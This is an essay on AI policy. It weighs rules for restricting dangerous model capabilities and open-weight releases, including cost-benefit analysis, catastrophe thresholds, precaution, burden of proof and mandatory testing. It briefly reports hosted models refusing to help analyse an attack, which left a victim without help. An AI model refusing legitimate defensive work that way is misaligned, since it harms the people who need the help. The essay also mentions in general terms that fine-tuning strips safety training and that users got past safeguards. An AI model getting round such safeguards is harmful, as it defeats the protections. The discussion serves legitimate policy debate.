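Reversibility favours holding a model back, since a government can repeal a restriction but can't recall a file once it is released. Other criteria may favour releasing it. According to the NCSC, the AI hacking tools of autumn 2026 gave attackers no abilities beyond those a typical attacker already had, but made it easy to attack many more targets. A regulator who cares most about how much a tool adds to each attacker's abilities would not restrict such a tool, while one who cares most about the number of targets might.

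Severity and enforceability can conflict even more sharply. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Nothing would need controlling more, but there would be no chokepoint, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Secrecy would fail too. If a government closed the physics departments, the physicists would wonder why, some would work it out, and a few would show off by telling their colleagues. Bostrom thinks a society could survive such a discovery only by watching everyone all the time. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. He admits that it could also keep a tyranny in power for good, and doesn't say whether it would be worth it.

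Counting how many of the six criteria favour a restriction won't resolve such conflicts, because one criterion may matter more than the other five together. We need a rule for combining them, and people have proposed at least four.

### Expected harm against benefit

The most familiar rule is to estimate the harm a release would add, estimate its benefits, and allow it if the benefits are larger. The calculation uses all six criteria. Uplift, scale and help to defenders determine the harm. Chokepoints and enforceability determine how much of that harm a restriction would prevent, and reversibility determines how long a mistake would last. The best argument for the rule is that it also counts the people a restriction hurts, such as patients who wait longer for a drug.

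The main objection to weighing expected benefits against expected harms is that nobody has the figures. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $1 billion a year but might help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. If society values preventing a death at $10 million, the epidemic would cost $10 trillion, so releasing the model is worthwhile only if it adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the epidemic. One expert may put the added chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, so they would reach opposite decisions about release using the same rule.

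We can't use track records to decide which expert to trust about rare risks. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it, but the second never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates every risk below that, some of them enormously. Under a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score higher. Real estimates differ by similar amounts. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

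US regulators have had this problem for decades. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains that the White House has reviewed significant rules by their costs and benefits since 1981, but that this method falls short when nobody can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence. The objection is much weaker for frequent harms such as ordinary cybercrime, because insurers and police can count the cases.

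### A threshold for catastrophe

Someone who distrusts such estimates may want to ask first whether a release could contribute to an irreversible catastrophe. This test would rule out any release that could, whatever its benefits, and leave the rest to an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposes a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks.

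The best defence of a threshold is that a society can learn from most mistakes but may not recover from a few. One decision rule for this situation, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A chapter of *Laws of Fear* describes the rule as appealing when the possible outcomes are extremely bad and science can't assign them probabilities, and gives global warming as an example. But in *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to leave people worse off. He accepts it under four conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

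That condition points to the main objection, which is that almost anything could contribute to a catastrophe, even a chemistry lesson. The threshold therefore needs a minimum probability, so officials must estimate probabilities again. Their estimates can be rougher, because they only have to judge which side of a line a risk falls on. That is easy when the risk is far from the line, but it doesn't help with the two experts above. A threshold must also require that the restriction would work. Otherwise it could justify Bostrom's universal surveillance, or a ban that burdens law-abiding people and stops nobody.

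Tse and colleagues make their threshold depend on how well prepared a society is. A model crosses it when the model's abilities, the people who could misuse them and the lack of control over their use together exceed what society can absorb. The same model might therefore be acceptable where companies check every order for synthetic DNA and unacceptable where they don't. This is sensible, but a developer can't publish weights only in the countries that check, so for a danger that crosses borders, the least prepared country may matter most.

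### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

In its strong form, the precautionary principle covers any serious potential harm, catastrophic or not. It puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that the harm is likely. People often defend it as insurance, accepting a modest loss now to avoid a large one later.

Bostrom adds that institutions able to stop a mass killing take years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days ahead, for instance if a blogger explained how anyone could misuse a laboratory's latest result. A government that waited for proof of the danger would then have no time to build the institutions.

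Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle is "literally paralyzing", because regulation and inaction both create risks and the principle forbids both. Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* gives his example of arsenic in drinking water, where the worst-case estimate was over 100 deaths a year. A stricter limit could create dangers of its own, so precaution does not settle the question, even though it seems to favour the limit. The same problem has already arisen with AI, when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face. The refusals were meant to avoid helping attackers, but they also left a victim without help.

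A weaker version of precaution avoids this objection. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that precaution about AI is compatible with support for innovation if both take full account of the losses from blocking something harmless. But a regulator can no longer use this version to decide what to do when the odds are unknown. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, after many years of work on the problem, describes the end of his essay as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists. Precaution seems most useful for justifying a short delay to test the model, when the option value of waiting is high and the harm from waiting is limited.

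### A presumption for free circulation

The opposite starting point is that information and tools should circulate unless someone gives a good reason to stop them. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, offers some support for this view, although he catalogues the ways in which true information can do harm. One of these hazards weakens the textbook comparison, because drawing attention to a particularly dangerous method can help an attacker who faces a vast number of options, even if that method is already in print. Yet Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to such hazards is to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness is that norms of truth-seeking are fragile, and convenient exceptions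 could destroy them. He leaves open whether such a commitment is better than choosing which fields to hold back.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the presumption on political grounds. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they list three features of a government action that should make it harder to justify:

- It responds to harms that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated them.
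- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model someone else misuses.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

By this standard, the June 2026 order against Fable needed a very strong justification because it had all three features. A law requiring tests would lack the third.

The main objection is that the evidence needed to overcome the presumption may be people's deaths. Farahany (2025), in *The AI Control Paradox, Open Source Models*, sets out a timeline for her law students at Duke. A developer releases a model in January, someone downloads it in February, modifies it in March, tests it in April and uses it to do harm in May, and the authorities notice in June. A society can survive that delay and learn from it when the harm is cybercrime, but if the harm is a contagious virus, the first good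 evidence might be an outbreak.

### Resilience or non-proliferation?

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to this is to prepare for the harm instead of trying to keep the capability scarce. They call the first approach resilience and the second non-proliferation. For computer security, resilience means paying people to find and report flaws, and helping schools, hospitals and power companies that can't defend themselves. For biology, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work whether or not an attacker used AI.

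The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that non-proliferation depends on a single barrier. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails all at once, and a society that relied on it will have few other defences. Maintaining the barrier as training gets cheaper would also require increasingly intrusive controls. The paper prefers "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops.

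Most of their list is hard to object to, but it doesn't settle whether to publish a dangerous model next month. They concede that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires and has done little of it. Until someone does that work, any model released will face only today's defences. By their own classification, encouraging open releases is also not a no-regret policy, because it would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

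The two approaches also overlap. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, because even if people will eventually invent everything, it matters whether the vaccine or the weapon comes first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limits on access might help in the short run, and say that if non-proliferation gains only a few months, governments should urgently use them to build resilience. A restriction meant to gain time should therefore come with a list of what defenders will do before it ends, because the case for delay is much weaker if nobody uses the time.

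### Classifying capabilities instead of "AI"

None of the four rules works well for everything that people call AI, but we can use different rules for different cases. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue systems, and that the media call them all "AI legislation". It proposes sorting such laws by the harm they address and the point at which they intervene. For capability restrictions, we can likewise classify each capability together with the form in which people get it, and choose the rule that fits.

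1. If the capability adds little to what people can already do, or could do only minor harm, presume that it may circulate.
2. If the harms are frequent enough to count, compare expected harm with benefit.
3. If there is good evidence that the capability could contribute to an irreversible catastrophe, and a restriction would work, apply the threshold.
4. If nobody yet knows which of these describes it, allow a short delay for testing.

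The form of access belongs in the classification because it determines who can use the capability. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like a developer's. Publishing weights gives the model to all of them at once. An ordinary user doesn't need to know how to remove the safeguards, because a professional team can remove them and post the altered model for anyone to download.

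Publishing a general-purpose model's weights releases all its abilities together, so the most dangerous one has to determine the class of the whole release. Developers may be able to leave some abilities out. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on data without hazardous material resist later retraining far better than models patched afterwards, and do as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give such a model the missing documents, and researchers don't yet know exactly which training texts produce which abilities.

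Categories can also be too coarse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a law may label all of insurance "high-risk" even though insurers use AI both to decide claims and to read scanned forms. "Biology" would also be too coarse, since it covers both homework on cell division and advice on a failed virus experiment.

### Three cases

The table applies the six criteria to three invented models. The judgements are illustrative and draw on the evidence available in late 2026. Someone with better information might fill in several cells differently.

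| | Hosted model explaining school chemistry | Open-weight model strong at finding software flaws | Hosted model giving expert help in virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal uplift | Almost none over a textbook | Large for unskilled attackers, unless they can already download an equal model | Probably meaningful for trained scientists, though no large laboratory trial has tested it |
| Scale of harm | Small | Many limited attacks, and perhaps one on a power grid | Rare, but possibly millions of victims |
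| Benefit to defenders | Little, though students gain a lot | Large where people patch quickly | Real, mostly for researchers whom a provider can identify |
| Chokepoint | None, since the facts are everywhere | Training chips before publication, almost nothing after | The provider's servers, and companies that make DNA to order |
| Enforceability | Easy but pointless | Fair at home before publication, poor abroad or afterwards | Good while the weights stay private and the safeguards hold |
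| Reversibility | The provider can withdraw access | Nobody can recall it, but it loses value as people fix flaws | The provider can withdraw access but can't stop an outbreak |
| Best comparison | Textbook | Firearm before publication, encryption after | Fissile material |
| Rule | Presume free circulation | Compare expected harm with benefit | Apply the catastrophe threshold |
| Result | Answer everyone | Give defenders a head start, then publish | Serve verified researchers only |

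The chemistry model is the easy case, but only while it explains what is in the syllabus. If tests showed that it could also work out why someone's attempt to make a poison had failed, it would no longer be like a textbook, and those answers would need a separate category.

For the model that finds software flaws, the firearm comparison fits the harm, which is mostly frequent and limited and which defenders can reduce. Once the weights are public, the encryption comparison better shows what a ban could achieve. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages similar to those in the table. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework the company helped to write, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI widened access through its own service, and it released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. If an equally good model were already available to download, the defenders'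 head start would achieve little and the developer might as well publish at once. If attackers were using such models to shut down power grids faster than operators could patch them, the harm would no longer resemble that of guns, and the developer should keep the weights private.

The virology model is the hardest to match with a comparison. A single answer about viruses resembles nuclear knowledge, which governments failed to contain. But a model on guarded servers that can advise on any experiment is more like nuclear material, because the provider can decide who uses it. Bostrom recommends the same arrangement for DNA synthesis machines. He would rather have a few closely monitored companies keep the machines and take orders than let anyone buy one.

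Several developments would change this answer. If a large trial showed that trained scientists did no better in the laboratory with the model than without it, the provider could open it to everyone. If someone published an equally capable open-weight model, refusing strangers would mostly inconvenience honest ones, and the effort should move to screening DNA orders. If strangers could get past the safeguards as easily as most novices did in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the restriction would be ineffective, and the provider would have to fix the safeguards or withdraw the virology help altogether.

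### What evidence can't settle

Most cells in the table contain claims someone could check. Trials can measure uplift, security agencies can count attacks, and software companies can record how long customers take to install a patch. The last two rows also depend on values.

Suppose everyone agrees that opening the virology model to all would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people, and would speed up research enough to save 150 lives a year. Someone who compares expected harm with expected benefit would open it, because the expected loss is 100 lives a year, but someone who thinks a society should give up a good deal to avoid a disaster on that scale would refuse. Since they agree on the facts, no experiment could show which of them is right.

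Liberty raises a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can quantify the harm done when a government limits people's freedom for reasons they could reasonably reject. A person who considers publishing model weights a right will want much stronger evidence of danger than one who considers it a business decision.

Fairness matters most in deciding who counts as a verified researcher. A scientist at a famous university will easily get verified, while one at a small laboratory in a poor country may never be. Surveys could measure how many people a verification rule excludes, but not how many would be too many. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that uses both open and closed models, argues in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that the safeguards on hosted models hold back almost only the users who follow the rules. The firm favors tiered access,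 with real accountability for those who get more.

Separating facts from values shows which disputes are worth testing in a trial and which need a vote in a legislature, but it doesn't resolve the disputes over values. When Farahany's students voted after debating whether to restrict open weights, monitor them or leave them open, they split almost evenly.

### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is too weak to settle the dispute. A fair burden depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let C be the harm from blocking a harmless model, L the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. Blocking has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C and releasing has an expected harm of p × L, so blocking is better when p is above C / (C + L). If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 50%, and whoever wants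 the restriction should have to show that the model is more likely dangerous than not. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times worse than blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1%, and in practice the developer has to show that the model is almost certainly safe.

So the burden of proof should depend on the stakes. Whoever wants to restrict help with school chemistry should bear it, but the developer should bear it for expert help in virology, at least once tests suggest real uplift. For the model that finds software flaws, the developer and the government could share it. The developer would have to test the model and warn the makers of vulnerable software, and a government that wanted a longer delay would have to show what defenders would do with the extra time.

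Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object that this brings back a p that nobody knows. They would be right, but any burden of proof implies some value for the cut-off. Anyone who says that those seeking a restriction must always prove the danger either considers the two mistakes about equally bad or thinks liberty outweighs the difference, and should say which.

Another way to put the burden on developers is to make them pay afterwards. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, proposes strict liability for the most powerful systems. A developer would have to pay for catastrophic harm even if it had been careful, as companies do for other unusually hazardous activities. This wouldn't require officials to predict anything, and it would give developers a reason to be cautious. But Tsalidis says that such harm could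 be too large for any insurer to absorb. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost a hundred times as much.

### Should tests decide?

In Anthropic's statement of July 2026, Amodei wrote that whether open models are riskier, and whether developers can reduce the risk, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Under his proposal, developers would have to test every sufficiently capable model, from any country, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (An alignment risk is that the model itself pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks that China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since it would suffer from them too.

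On a podcast, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only it could easily follow, and so eliminate its competitors. Kahn (2026) reports the exchange that followed in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain level. Sacks answered that any agency for regulating AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. He wrote that models would wait in line for approval and that China wouldn't accept the same constraints. He added that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas he thinks it is too powerful to centralise.

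Kahn sides with Amodei and compares AI safety rules to San Francisco's restaurant regulations. Large chains probably find those regulations easier to follow, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This is a fair reply to the claim that safety rules must destroy competition, although far fewer companies can afford to train a frontier model than to open a restaurant. The comparison doesn't show that the AI tests would work, because food inspectors know what a dangerous kitchen looks like, while people who test AI models are still finding out what to look for.

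Open-weight models are especially hard to test. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, so a tester has to try to remove the safeguards and then measure what is left, which takes full access to the weights. Amodei wants the same tests for open and hosted models, but the limit could still be stricter for open ones, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

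Testing also requires someone to choose a passing score. Mishcon de Reya thinks that exempting smaller developers is the right structure, but that AI labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 supports involving others, since an outside body might have noticed beforehand that even perfect plans couldn't reach the company's threshold for significant risk. The choice also depends on how much risk people will tolerate, which is another reason not to leave it to a company that profits from the release. Governments have conflicts of interest too, as EFF's complaint about the Fable order suggests, so whoever sets the score should publish it before the results come in.

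Other critics doubt that there is enough evidence yet to justify any restriction. In Farahany's summary, Daniel Ho of Stanford points out that policymakers often cite an exercise in which students used AI to plan a biological weapon within an hour, although the students could have found the same information on Wikipedia. Ho would collect reports of actual harm, as drug regulators do. He also warns that caution can spread further than anyone intended. After some political science research at Stanford appeared to have broken election law, the university required a legal review of all research on elections, and the work stopped just when people needed it. Reports of harm would be valuable for software attacks, where there are many to count, but would come too late for a pandemic, so Ho's proposal can replace tests for only some capabilities.

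Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should happen when a model fails a test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild step that, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They fear a licensing system in which officials decide which models anyone may publish. Amodei calls the tests mandatory in his statement but doesn't say what a failing developer would have to do. The consequence could depend on the capability that failed. If a model is too good at finding software flaws, its developer might have to delay release for a few months while software makers repair the flaws it found. If a model could help someone obtain a pandemic virus, its developer might have to keep it on its own servers until it had removed that ability.
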